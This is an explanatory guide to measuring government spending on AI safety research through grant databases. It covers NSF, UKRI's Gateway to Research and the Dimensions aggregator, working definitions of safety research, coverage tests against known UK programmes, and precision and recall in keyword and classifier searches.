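# Using government research databases to measure public spending on AI safety

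## What grant databases record and what is being measured

Governments pay for much academic research through grants, which are sums that a funding agency awards to a university, company or other organisation for a stated project over a fixed period. Many agencies publish a searchable grant database that usually gives the title, abstract, amount, dates and recipient of each award. A growing number of these awards concern artificial intelligence, so analysts can use the databases to estimate how much public money goes into making AI systems safe, and how that compares with spending on making them more capable or using them in other fields.

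Interest in measuring public spending on AI safety comes partly from a commitment governments made in 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI. It asks governments to consider long-term public investment in research "to spur innovation in trustworthy AI", a government umbrella term for safety, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and accountability. Checking whether a government is following the Recommendation requires some count of the money. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* reports that analysts had no comprehensive method for comparing AI research funding across countries and agencies, so they used publications and patents as stand-ins and assumed that output tracks spending.

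*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024, calls on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. To show how neglected the work is, it cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, although this is a share of papers rather than budgets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the one-third target alongside OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI. Companies rarely publish a breakdown of their research budgets, but public funders publish their grants, so outsiders have a much better chance of checking public funders against the target.

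An outsider can also compare an agency's spending with its stated priorities. *Trust Issues*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) named advancing "the frontiers of trustworthy AI" as its main goal in its fiscal year 2024 budget request.

### One grant record, field by field

NSF funds research across science and engineering, and its public database goes back to 1989. Award 2619080, from August 2026, is a fairly ordinary entry. These are the main fields in NSF's record of it:

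| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | "Collaborative Research: … Resource-Efficient and Private Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models" |
| Abstract | One paragraph for the general reader, one technical paragraph and a standard closing sentence |
| Amount | $120,000 estimated in total; $120,000 obligated, all in fiscal year 2026 |
| Dates | Awarded 14 August 2026; runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 |
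| Recipient | Texas A&M University |
| NSF unit | Division of Electrical, Communications and Cyber Systems, in the Directorate for Engineering |
| Programme element code | 756400, a circuits-and-systems programme |
| Programme reference codes | 075Z and 153E, with the names "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and "Wireless comm & sig processing" |

The title and abstract contain most of the information about what the researchers will do. The Texas A&M project, for example, is about fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. It aims to fine-tune models with less memory and computing power, keep sensitive training data private, and test the methods on healthcare problems.

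"Obligated" money is money that NSF has formally committed. For some grants it is less than the estimated total because NSF commits the money in stages, but for this grant the two figures match. NSF committed the full $120,000 in a fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and the research runs from 2027 to the end of 2029, so an analyst has to decide which years to count the money in.

"Collaborative Research" at the start of the title means that several institutions share the project and each has its own award, so counting records counts the project more than once. The $120,000 is only Texas A&M's part. Adding up the award amounts gives the correct total as long as the partners' records are included.

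According to a guide from the University of North Carolina (UNC), element codes identify the programme that the money came from, while reference codes often mark themes that run across NSF's directorates. An element code is therefore a programme label, the name or code of a funding scheme. A reference code such as 075Z is more like a subject code, a category from a fixed list that an applicant, a funder or a piece of software attaches to a grant. The grant in this record is about language models, but the money came from a circuits programme in the engineering directorate, so an analyst who searched only NSF's computer science programmes would miss it.

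Codes also change. In April 2024, NSF lengthened its element codes from four digits to six by adding two zeros to the end, according to the notes to NSF (2025), an archived copy of the award data. Code 7564 became 756400, for example, so an exact search for the old code in the current records would find nothing.

### Who fills in the fields

The applicant supplies only part of the public record. Under NSF's *Chapter II*, the part of its guide on preparing proposals, the applicant requests a start date and duration, writes a summary of up to a page and submits a budget. NSF takes the organisation's name and address from a federal registration system and uses the budget to work out the final award amount.

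The abstract is NSF's own document rather than a copy of the applicant's summary, which the guide tells applicants not to write as an abstract. Once NSF staff have recommended a project for funding, a programme officer may ask the lead researcher for help with the public abstract and title, according to the agency rule quoted in Social Science Space's *NSF Changes Guidelines for Informative Titles, Abstracts*. The same rule describes the abstract as a text that "justifies the expenditure of Federal funds". Titles also have a public purpose, and a notice reproduced in UC Merced's *NSF Clarifies Policy on Abstracts and Titles* (2014) requires them to describe the research in nontechnical terms as far as possible.

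The NSF award abstracts that an analyst searches are partly a public defence of decisions the agency has already made, so their wording may reflect what the public and politicians want to hear as well as the research itself. They are also short, whereas a full proposal includes a project description of up to 15 pages. Proposals are confidential, however, and NSF's *Award Search Overview* confirms that the database provides only the abstracts.

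Grant records also appear in research information systems, which are national or institutional databases that link projects to their funders, people and outputs. Many universities run one. Augusta University's entry *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* contains the description, dates and amount of an NSF grant, plus topic labels that software generated from the award text. Other entries contain much less: the description in Arizona Board of Regents' *Towards Non-Conservative Learning-Aided Robustness for Cyber-Physical Safety and Security*, a $501,835 NSF grant on robustness, is just the title written twice. When an institution's entry has this little detail, the funder's own record is the place to look.

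### The safety share

The quantity that most of this work is after is the safety share:

$$\text{safety share} = \frac{\text{money for AI safety grants}}{\text{money for all AI grants}}$$

Neither half has a natural boundary. Some real grants show where the difficulties lie.

AI safety research broadly aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, though some definitions are narrower or wider than others. The $270,913 grant to Augusta University clearly qualifies. It funds methods of checking whether a system with machine-learned parts, such as a self-driving car, will meet its safety requirements in unfamiliar surroundings. The researchers plan to test the methods on small-scale autonomous cars. The money came through NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme, whose synopsis distinguishes safety from performance. According to the synopsis, better accuracy, efficiency and scalability are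 not enough for safety, which also requires monitoring for unsafe behaviour and systems that withstand extreme events. Augusta University lists the whole sum under NSF, but the grant description credits a partnership with Open Philanthropy, a private funder, which complicates using the record to measure public spending.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unfamiliar, noisy or hostile inputs. NSF awarded Michigan State University $180,000 for *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks*, a project to develop theory about one way of making models robust, which is to train them on inputs deliberately altered to fool them. Some analysts would count all robustness research as safety. Others would want to know whether the hostile inputs are connected to serious harm.

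Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that an aligned system should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. The University of Massachusetts Amherst received $599,969 for NSF's *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. Most people would count that grant as safety spending, but one reason given in its abstract is to improve the "reliability and utility" of AI systems, and a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. Gan argues more generally that legitimate safety research can advance capability and that the two are hard to tell apart.

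Capability research is meant mainly to make AI systems perform better or do more. The Texas A&M grant fits this category because its main purpose is to make fine-tuning more efficient, but a good part of the project is about privacy, which falls under trustworthy AI. An analyst who assigns each grant one primary focus will count the whole $120,000 as capability research. An analyst who is measuring trustworthy AI and allows several aims per grant could include some of it in the numerator.

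Application research uses existing AI methods to answer questions in another field. For example, NSF is funding researchers to use AI to discover new algorithms for numerical linear algebra, the mathematics behind much scientific computing. In the abstract, the researchers call their framework "trustworthy" because formal proof software will verify the algorithms. A search for "trustworthy" would return this grant, although its subject is mathematics, not AI safety.

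Research that applies AI to other fields matters most for the denominator. The OECD counts a project as AI-related if it helps to create AI tools or uses existing ones to make a novel contribution to another field, such as medicine. This works well for measuring how far AI has spread through research, but it makes the denominator much larger than counting only work on AI itself would.

A hypothetical agency spends $200 million on AI grants. Half pays for applications of AI in other fields. The other half pays for work on AI itself: $5 million for alignment, $10 million for robustness and $85 million for capability research.

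| Counted as safety | Share of all AI grants ($200m) | Share of grants for AI itself ($100m) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only ($5m) | 2.5% | 5% |
| Alignment and robustness ($15m) | 7.5% | 15% |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, and the grants are the same in every cell.

The one-third target has a similar ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues describe a third of the AI research budget as comparable to what funders spend on AI capabilities. Both descriptions fit only if roughly another third goes to neither safety nor capability. If the invented agency split its $100 million for AI itself equally between safety and capability, safety would get $50 million, a quarter of all the AI money. Bengio and colleagues also count a broad range of work as safety, including robustness, interpretability (understanding the inner workings of models), reducing bias, and defences against AI-enabled threats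 such as cyberattacks. An estimate that counts only alignment therefore can't fairly test whether a funder has met the target.

### Precision and recall

No search finds exactly the grants that fit the definitions. Precision and recall measure how far off a search is. Precision is the share of selected grants that belong to the category, and recall is the share of grants in the category that the search finds.

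Suppose a database contains 80 relevant grants. A search returns 50, and an analyst who reads them finds that 40 are relevant. Precision is 40/50, or 80%, and recall is 40/80, or 50%. The 10 irrelevant grants raise the total, while the 40 missed grants lower it. The number of grants returned divided by the true number of relevant grants always equals recall divided by precision, which here is 0.5/0.8 = 50/80 = 0.625.

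The safety share is accurate if the safety total and the total for all AI grants are off by the same proportion. If this search were the one for safety grants, the total for all AI grants were correct, and the grants were all of similar value, a true safety share of 8% would come out as 5%. A believable total is also weak evidence of a good search. A search that returned 80 grants, only 40 of them relevant, would match the true count of 80 even though half its results were wrong.

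Precision is easier to check than recall, because the analyst only has to read the grants the search returned, while checking recall requires looking through the rest of the database. If the 80 relevant grants are in a database of 10,000, the 40 that the search missed are among the 9,950 it did not return, and a random sample of 100 of those would most likely contain none of the 40. Analysts therefore need more targeted ways to find missed grants, such as a second search with different terms.

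To estimate the safety share, an analyst first chooses the databases and finds out what they leave out, then fixes a definition of safety. The analyst next finds the AI grants, using the databases' own codes, keywords or both, and sorts them into safety, capability and application. The analyst then tests whether the result reflects the research or only the wording of the abstracts, and finally converts the grants into sums of money that are comparable across years and countries.

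## Choosing databases and finding out what they leave out

Most grant databases cover one agency or one group of agencies, so an analyst who chooses a database is also choosing which agencies' spending to count. That choice can change the result more than any later step.

### The main public databases

Seven public sources are the usual starting points for the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and China.

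| Database | Whose awards | Text in a typical record | Large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Award Search (US) | NSF | Title and abstract | Every other agency |
| NIH RePORTER (US) | National Institutes of Health (NIH) and some other health agencies | Title and abstract | Most research outside health |
| USAspending (US) | Nearly all federal agencies, for contracts as well as grants | Short description | Abstracts; classified awards |
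| Gateway to Research, or GtR (UK) | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Title and usually an abstract | Other government bodies; block grants to universities |
| CORDIS (EU) | The EU's research framework programmes, such as Horizon Europe | Title and statement of objectives | National funding by member states |
| KAKEN (Japan) | Grants-in-Aid for Scientific Research | Title, summary and reports, mostly in Japanese | Programmes of other agencies; budgets of national institutes |
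| NSFC project records (China) | National Natural Science Foundation of China | Title; abstracts mainly for completed projects | Ministry programmes, local government and defence |

No single US source has both wide coverage and good descriptions. USAspending covers the most agencies, but its one- or two-line descriptions are rarely enough to tell a safety project from any other AI project, so it works better as a check on totals. NSF Award Search and NIH RePORTER have proper abstracts but cover far fewer funders. RePORTER also creates a new record for a project each year it is funded, so a five-year grant normally appears five times, each time with that year's funding. As with NSF's collaborative projects, the analyst should add up the amounts rather than count the records.

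CORDIS covers EU programmes well, and its records link each project to its call for proposals. It can't give a national total for France or Germany, though, because national governments pay for most public research in Europe. KAKEN covers Japan's main scheme for research that academics propose themselves, but not the strategic programmes of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. China's NSFC mostly funds basic research, and its records include subject codes that help identify AI grants. A standard NSFC grant runs for about four years, so a search that relies on the abstracts of completed projects will be several years out of date.

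The coverage test below depends on Gateway to Research, which is published by UKRI, the umbrella body for the UK's research councils, the business-funding agency Innovate UK, and Research England, which funds English universities. According to UKRI's *A guide to Gateway to Research*, the database has about 170,000 projects that started in 2006 or later, and UKRI updates it every three months. It leaves out Research England's funding, most of which is distributed by formula as block grants. UKRI also withholds 3.6% of projects because they are flagged "Do Not Publish" or because it hasn't yet identified the funder.

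Keyword searches can miss some published records. If a project has no abstract, or its abstract contained sensitive information, UKRI publishes a standard notice instead, so a search can match only the title.

The amounts in GtR can also lead an analyst to overstate public spending. For Innovate UK projects, GtR shows both the project's cost and the grant. In UKRI's example, two companies have project costs totalling £489,268 but grants totalling only £342,488, so using the costs would overstate public spending by 43%. When a project moves to another university, the original record keeps the full amount while the new one shows the unspent remainder, so adding the two counts the remainder twice.

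Anyone can download GtR's records through an application programming interface (API), which lets a computer program request data directly, but UKRI doesn't currently support the API. Each request returns at most 100 records, so downloading everything takes around 1,700 requests. A failed request can keep returning the same error for up to ten minutes. An analyst should compare the number of records downloaded with the published total, since grants on a few lost pages would otherwise seem to be missing from the database.

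Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026), in *Demystifying Funding*, rebuilt the database this way and got 173,220 projects. Searching by researcher name misses 22,519 of these because they have no people attached. A bigger problem for measuring policy is that GtR doesn't publicly link projects to the funding calls they came from. Governments usually run a safety programme by issuing a call, and GtR offers no dependable way to list the projects funded through it. Thorne and colleagues tried to restore the links by matching titles, dates and funders, and connected about 30% of the applications in the councils' decision records to a call.

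### What an aggregator adds

An aggregator collects records from many funders and puts them in one format. Dimensions, a research information system from the company Digital Science, gathers grant records from public sites, standardises the names of funders and recipients, and uses its own software to assign each grant to a field of research.

*Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used Dimensions to study US government grants. It covered 235,692 competitive grants that started between January 2017 and May 2023, of which 19,459 were for AI. The report gives AI's share as roughly 9% of all grants, steady from year to year, although the two totals give 8.3%. AI received about 8% of the money.

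The main benefit of using an aggregator was wider coverage. NSF and NIH awarded 67% of all the grants but only about 55% of the AI grants (roughly 8,800 from NSF and 2,000 from NIH). The Navy awarded another 2,300 AI grants, more than NIH. AI made up 28% of the Navy's grants, compared with 2% of NIH's. An analyst who used only NSF Award Search and NIH RePORTER would have missed more than two-fifths of the AI grants in Dimensions.

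Combining so many sources also meant a lot of data cleaning. The original data had 64 names for funders, which Schoeberl and Dohmen reduced to 45 agencies with the help of experts. NSF's grants appeared under seven directorates, and the Air Force appeared under two names. Schoeberl and Dohmen also removed several state bodies listed among the federal ones. The American Institute for Cancer Research, a charity, stayed on the list. Some grants gave the funder only as the Department of Defense, which does not award competitive grants itself, so they put those grants in a miscellaneous category.

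Cleaning the data can't fix poor reporting by the agencies. Schoeberl and Dohmen call variation in how agencies report their grants "a key limitation" however the data are collected. If one agency publishes every award promptly and another publishes late or leaves out amounts, the second will seem to spend less on AI even if both spend the same amount.

To check the data, they read the titles and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen grants and found that the fields were mostly accurate. About 8% of grants in the full data are AI grants, so the sample would contain only about 16, which isn't many for judging the AI label. This check also can't reveal grants that are missing from Dimensions.

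The AI label is a Dimensions category called "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". It may include image-processing work that involves no AI and leave out a medical project that uses AI if the software files the project under medicine. The software is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect its classification rules. To estimate the share of funding that goes to safety, an analyst can best use Dimensions to find out which agencies matter, then go to those agencies' own databases for the full text and codes.

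### Spending that leaves no grant record

Coverage is the share of a government's relevant spending that appears in a given database. Some spending is missing because the records are incomplete, but much of it is missing because it was never awarded as a grant.

The most important omission for AI safety is probably the work of staff at government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs its own researchers to test AI models. Their salaries come out of the department's budget, so there is no award, title or abstract to search for. Some databases include in-house research. NIH RePORTER lists projects by NIH's own scientists, and GtR has an "intramural" category, but it doesn't cover the AI Security Institute, which is outside UKRI.

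Public records cover only some defence research. Dimensions contains thousands of military AI grants, but armed forces also buy research through contracts. USAspending lists US contracts, but many of the descriptions are too short to classify with confidence. Classified work has no public record, and sometimes outsiders can see only that a programme exists. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*, for example, describes a partnership that the UK government launched in November 2024, with universities, two government departments and unnamed intelligence agencies among its members. An analyst can list the laboratory as a known gap but can't find out what the agencies spend on it.

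Block funding pays for research without attaching the money to a project. A professor whose salary comes from a university's block funding could spend years on AI safety without appearing in a grant database. This distorts comparisons between countries, because a grant database will show a smaller share of public research in countries where universities depend mainly on block funding than in countries where they depend mainly on competitive grants.

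Governments and companies also support research with computing time or credits instead of cash. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million of public money for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, along with up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits don't belong in a total for public spending because they are private and the suppliers set the prices. Free time on a publicly owned supercomputer should be included, but grant records rarely list its monetary value.

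### Testing coverage with known programmes

An analyst can test a database's coverage by looking for programmes that certainly exist:

1. Before opening the database, write down every known AI safety programme, using budgets, ministerial announcements and institutes' websites. For each one, note the amount, who pays and who makes the awards.
2. Look up the individual awards by title, then by lead researcher, then by organisation.
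3. Divide the money found by the money on the list.

The analyst has to list the programmes before searching the database. A list drawn from search results will contain only programmes that the database already holds, so coverage will look close to perfect. Measuring coverage by money also matters because one large programme can be worth more than dozens of small grants combined.

The UK is a good test case because several public bodies there fund AI safety by different routes. The list below starts with the item most likely to be in GtR.

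**Systemic AI Safety Grants.** Systemic safety means protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI, rather than making the models safer. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that won up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports a first-round budget of £4 million, out of £8.5 million for the whole scheme.

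The projects ought to be in GtR because UKRI administers the grants. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants from the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), says that the Institute chooses the winners, while two parts of UKRI, Innovate UK and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), handle the reviews and awards. It also says that for projects with international partners, UKRI pays the lead UK organisation under its standard terms.

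The analyst has to search for each of the 20 projects by title, because only five of the titles contain the word "safety". One University of Oxford project, for example, is called "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". Searching by lead researcher may fail for company-led projects, because GtR publishes only the project manager for awards that go through Innovate UK's own system. Searching by organisation can also mislead. UKRI's *GtR Data Explained* notes that a project which changes hands appears under its last lead organisation, which may not be the one in the original announcement.

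Searching for the AI Security Institute as a funder could return nothing even if the database holds all 20 records. In April 2026, UKRI began to identify programmes that it manages for other public bodies, some of which it had credited to funders such as Innovate UK. The Institute isn't yet on UKRI's list of bodies it can identify, so the records probably name EPSRC or Innovate UK. But Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report from one of the 20 projects, names the Institute as the project's funder and adds that two UKRI programmes gave further support.

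**The Alignment Project** is the AI Security Institute's international fund for alignment research. It opened with £15 million, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, and has since grown to about £27 million for 60 projects. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services, so only part of the £27 million is British public money. Most of the 60 projects are probably missing from GtR, because the Institute leads the fund and GtR covers only UKRI's own awards and the programmes it manages. Any projects that UKRI paid for could still be there.

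GtR probably leaves out Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), because ARIA is separate from UKRI and makes its own awards. ARIA is a British public body that backs ambitious and risky research. Its *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The programme aims to have AI agents build mathematical models of critical systems, such as infrastructure, and verify that they are safe.

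ARIA's website lists the projects, so researchers can add them by hand. Some of the money goes to institutions abroad, such as the University of Pisa and Tallinn University of Technology, and some goes to independent researchers. A keyword search for AI safety would not match titles such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", so these projects might be hard to find even in a database that included ARIA.

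In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute to pay for research, technical standards and the testing of new AI systems. Because this is an increase in the Institute's budget rather than a set of grants, none of it will appear in GtR unless the Institute passes some on through UKRI.

| Programme | Amount | Who makes the awards | Expected in GtR? |
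|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, first round | Up to £4m | UKRI, on behalf of the AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Alignment Project | About £27m | AI Security Institute and partners | Probably not |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | ARIA | No |
| Extra AI Security Institute funding | £120m | None: an institute's budget | No |

The last column follows from how each programme works and from UKRI's rules for publishing projects. An analyst would still have to look up the individual awards to confirm it.

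If the column is right, GtR contains only one of the three grant programmes, which accounts for £4 million of their combined £90 million, or about 4%. Including the Institute's £120 million lowers coverage to 2%. The entry for the Alignment Project is uncertain, and if its awards are in GtR after all, coverage of the three grant programmes would rise to £31 million, or 34%. The Alignment Project is therefore the first thing to look up.

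These percentages are rough for other reasons too. The £59 million is a programme budget, and ARIA is still accepting applications for part of it. ARIA is also one of the Alignment Project's backers, so the two amounts may overlap. The list also omits some funding, such as the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which offers researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 per project.

The research councils fund work on robustness, verification and privacy through their ordinary schemes, so low coverage of named programmes doesn't mean that GtR contains almost no safety research. The test can't measure how much of that work is in GtR, because ministers don't announce those grants individually and nobody has an independent list of them. The test does show that a UK total from GtR alone would mostly reflect the research councils' choices and would leave out the largest programmes that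 the government presents as AI safety.

### Filling the gaps without distorting the share

Adding missing safety programmes by hand, without also adding other missing AI programmes, inflates the safety share. Suppose GtR contained £1 billion of AI grants, including £30 million (3%) for safety. Adding the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI would put another £86 million into both the safety total and the AI total, raising the safety share to 10.7%.

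But the government also pays for AI outside GtR that has nothing to do with safety, such as military systems and supercomputers. If that spending came to another £1 billion, safety's share would be 5.6%. The first correction would have been too large because someone looking for safety spending finds the missing safety programmes but not the other missing AI spending.

One solution is to run the coverage test twice, once with known safety programmes and once with known programmes for AI in general. If the database contains a similar fraction of each, the safety share may be about right even though both totals are too low. If the fractions are very different, it is safer to limit the claim to the funders that the database covers. With GtR, for example, that means reporting UKRI's safety share instead of the UK's.

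### Counts from announcements

Analysts can also measure public spending without the databases, by adding up what governments announce. One analyst did this in 2026 while tracing the history of AI safety, in a table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026 that includes grants, publications and the founding of organisations. The table lists about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million for ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada's AI safety institute, $20 million for NSF and $19.7 million for Australia's institute. Three smaller entries for US and EU bodies bring the government total to about $339 million, and the two British bodies account for 69% of it.

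A count like this will be far higher for the UK than one from GtR. The AI Security Institute's $159 million consists of £100 million for the Institute and the government taskforce it grew out of, plus the Alignment Project. Most of the figure is an organisation's budget, little or none of which would appear in GtR. The same goes for ARIA's $74 million.

For the United States, the difference probably runs the other way. NSF's $20 million is for a single programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which has "safe" in its name and was announced with a round total. NSF also funds research on robustness and alignment through general programmes in computer science, statistics and engineering. Those grants can be found through NSF Award Search, but an event table omits them because they have no announcement to record. In the table, the two British bodies spend almost 12 times as much on AI safety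 as NSF. That ratio compares the full budget of a government institute and a £59 million research programme with one funding scheme at one US agency, so it is very weak evidence of which country spends more.

The two methods also record money at different times. An announcement can put several years of spending on a single date, before any of the money is paid out. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million that the UK announced in October 2026 to $161 million. Adding it to the event table would double the figure for the AI Security Institute, even though the Institute could not have spent any of it yet. A grant database records money only after a funder makes an award, which may be a year or more after the announcement.

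Some announced money is never paid out. The clearest example in the event table is the FTX Future Fund, a private philanthropic fund that pledged about $160 million at its launch but paid out $18.7 million. It closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The table lists such pledges separately from grants. Governments are less likely to go bankrupt, but they do cut and rename programmes, so anyone counting announcements needs to check later how much was paid.

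Shared programmes can lead to double counting. Canada's institute and ARIA both support the Alignment Project, so a table that counts the whole project under the UK and also counts Canada's and ARIA's full budgets may include some money twice. Award records can have the same problem. For example, Open Philanthropy helped to fund an NSF grant to Augusta University. An analyst has to subtract co-funders' money before comparing countries.

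Trends are even harder to measure from announcements. The event table shows an apparent surge in government money from 2023, partly because the compiler covered recent years in much more detail than earlier ones, although new institutes did open then. Databases with stable publication rules are better for measuring trends, as long as they include the relevant programmes.

For a single country, it is best to use both methods and reconcile them programme by programme. If a programme appears in both, the award records should replace the announced figure, since they show what the funder committed and to whom. Programmes that appear only in announcements can go in a separate column, with a note on whether the money is for grants, an institute's budget or credits. The safety share should use only the award records unless the analyst has collected announcements about AI in general as thoroughly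 as those about safety.

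## Deciding what counts as AI safety research

After choosing the databases, the analyst has to write a definition of AI safety research to decide which grants to count, because researchers haven't agreed on one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the field has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the main research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

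### Four working definitions

ETO's broad definition covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in the real world, with "minimal adverse side effects".

For its study of NSF grants, FAS took a list of trustworthy AI characteristics published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and reduced it to four clusters: interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy.

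A third definition covers the most advanced ("frontier") models and misalignment, which is when AI systems pursue aims their developers or users don't intend. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a tracker of conference papers, uses this definition and classifies reliability, explanation of ordinary models, and fairness separately.

The narrowest definition counts only research meant to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as a mass-casualty attack or a permanent loss of human control.

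| Definition | Robustness | Explainability | Fairness | Privacy | Governance | Human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | In | In | In | Mostly out | Partly in | In |
| FAS's four clusters | In | In | In | In | Out | Out |
| Frontier and misalignment | Partly in | Partly in | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Catastrophic risk only | Conditional | Conditional | Out | Out | Conditional | Conditional |

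"Conditional" means that a grant counts only if its stated purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. "Out" sometimes means only that the definition has no category for the topic. For example, FAS had no cluster for governance, so a governance grant would count only if it fitted one of the four clusters. Robustness is partly in under the frontier definition, which counts research on stopping people from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice but not research on keeping a medical scanner accurate.

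In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) object to definitions of AI safety that focus on frontier systems. They classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, counting as safety only work on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. By that definition, safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro argue that, under the usual definition, possible future catastrophes count as safety problems while existing harm to Black people counts as mere bias.

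That result is partly due to the sorting rules, which allowed each paper only one class and put research on discrimination in the ethics class. This is a good reason not to publish a narrow figure alone. A funder could spend heavily on preventing discrimination by AI systems and still appear to spend almost nothing on preventing harm from AI.

### What ETO includes and leaves out

ETO's definition is the most useful of the four for sorting grants because ETO has written down how to handle difficult cases. The main subject of the research has to be safety, so a short section on social impact isn't enough. General work on making AI more accurate or efficient is normally excluded, even though better accuracy can also make a system more robust.

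Developers don't always state what a system is for, so ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Research on preventing self-driving cars from killing people therefore counts even if nobody has written that the cars should avoid doing so. The side effects also have to come directly from a system in use, so an article about AI gradually destabilising certain types of government would not qualify.

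These topics are normally in:

- robustness, including to hostile inputs and unfamiliar data
- explainability
- alignment, and specifying a system's goals correctly
- unwanted bias, and putting a specific idea of fairness into practice
- monitoring, control and testing of systems in use
- governance measures, training and human-computer interaction that affect how a system performs or what harm it does

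These are normally out:

- most research on privacy-preserving machine learning
- arguments about what fairness or ethics ought to mean
- research agendas and studies of the research field itself
- AI used against problems that exist independently of AI, such as crime or network intrusions

ETO counts only some governance research as AI safety research because it considers public policy research less likely to qualify. Such research usually concerns the incentives of people who build AI, rather than how to build or deploy it safely. For example, a grant to write testing guidelines for developers would probably count, but a grant to study tax breaks for careful developers probably would not. ETO leaves out articles whose subject is unclear.

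Of the NSF grants described earlier, the definition would include Augusta University's work on testing self-driving cars, Michigan State's work on robustness and the University of Massachusetts's work on alignment. It would exclude the Texas A&M project, which combines efficiency with privacy.

ETO treats an article as less likely to be about safety if it presents better scores on standard tests as the main evidence of its value. This rule works less well for grants because their abstracts describe planned work and so rarely contain any scores.

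### How ETO's classifier works

ETO wanted to apply its definition to far more articles than people could read, so it trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. ETO's *Documentation* describes most of the procedure:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not.
2. ETO added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and split the collection into sets for development (15%), validation (15%) and training (70%).
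3. Using the development set, ETO assembled 83 labelling functions, which are simple rules that each guess whether an article is about safety. Of these, 69 looked for keywords, text patterns or publication dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar titles. ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74%.
4. Software combined the functions' guesses into a provisional label for each article, and ETO trained the classifier on those labels.
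5. ETO tested the classifier on the validation set, then ran it on the English-language AI articles in its collection of scholarly literature.

The method saves a lot of reading, because a rule that takes minutes to write can label thousands of articles. Each rule mislabels some articles, but the classifier can still be accurate if the rules make different mistakes.

On the validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. People also found the definition hard to apply. Other CSET researchers who independently marked 256 of the articles agreed with the original label only 75% of the time. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because it would still be based on human judgement.

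The precision figure may also be too high for the full collection. ETO chose the articles for annotation partly from conferences and workshops where safety research was likely to appear. Its published scores imply that about 30% of the annotated articles in the validation set were about safety, whereas the share in AI research as a whole is closer to 2%.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 AI articles are about safety. At ETO's recall, the classifier finds 16 of them. If it mislabels 1% of the other 980, it adds about 10 irrelevant articles. Precision falls to about 62%, and the measured share is 2.6% instead of 2%. An analyst who builds a classifier for grants should therefore check a random sample of the grants it selects from the real database, rather than rely on its score on a test set full of safety grants.

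### ETO's results count papers, not money

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports roughly 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

The newest figures in ETO's Research Almanac, its online collection of research statistics, cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at a US organisation, 21% of the total, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation, or 12%. Germany, the UK and India follow with between 2,300 and 2,600 each. Both percentages imply a worldwide total of about 56,000 articles.

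According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in all. The updated share for AI safety would then be about 2.8%, though it could easily be 2.5% or 3% because the inputs are rounded.

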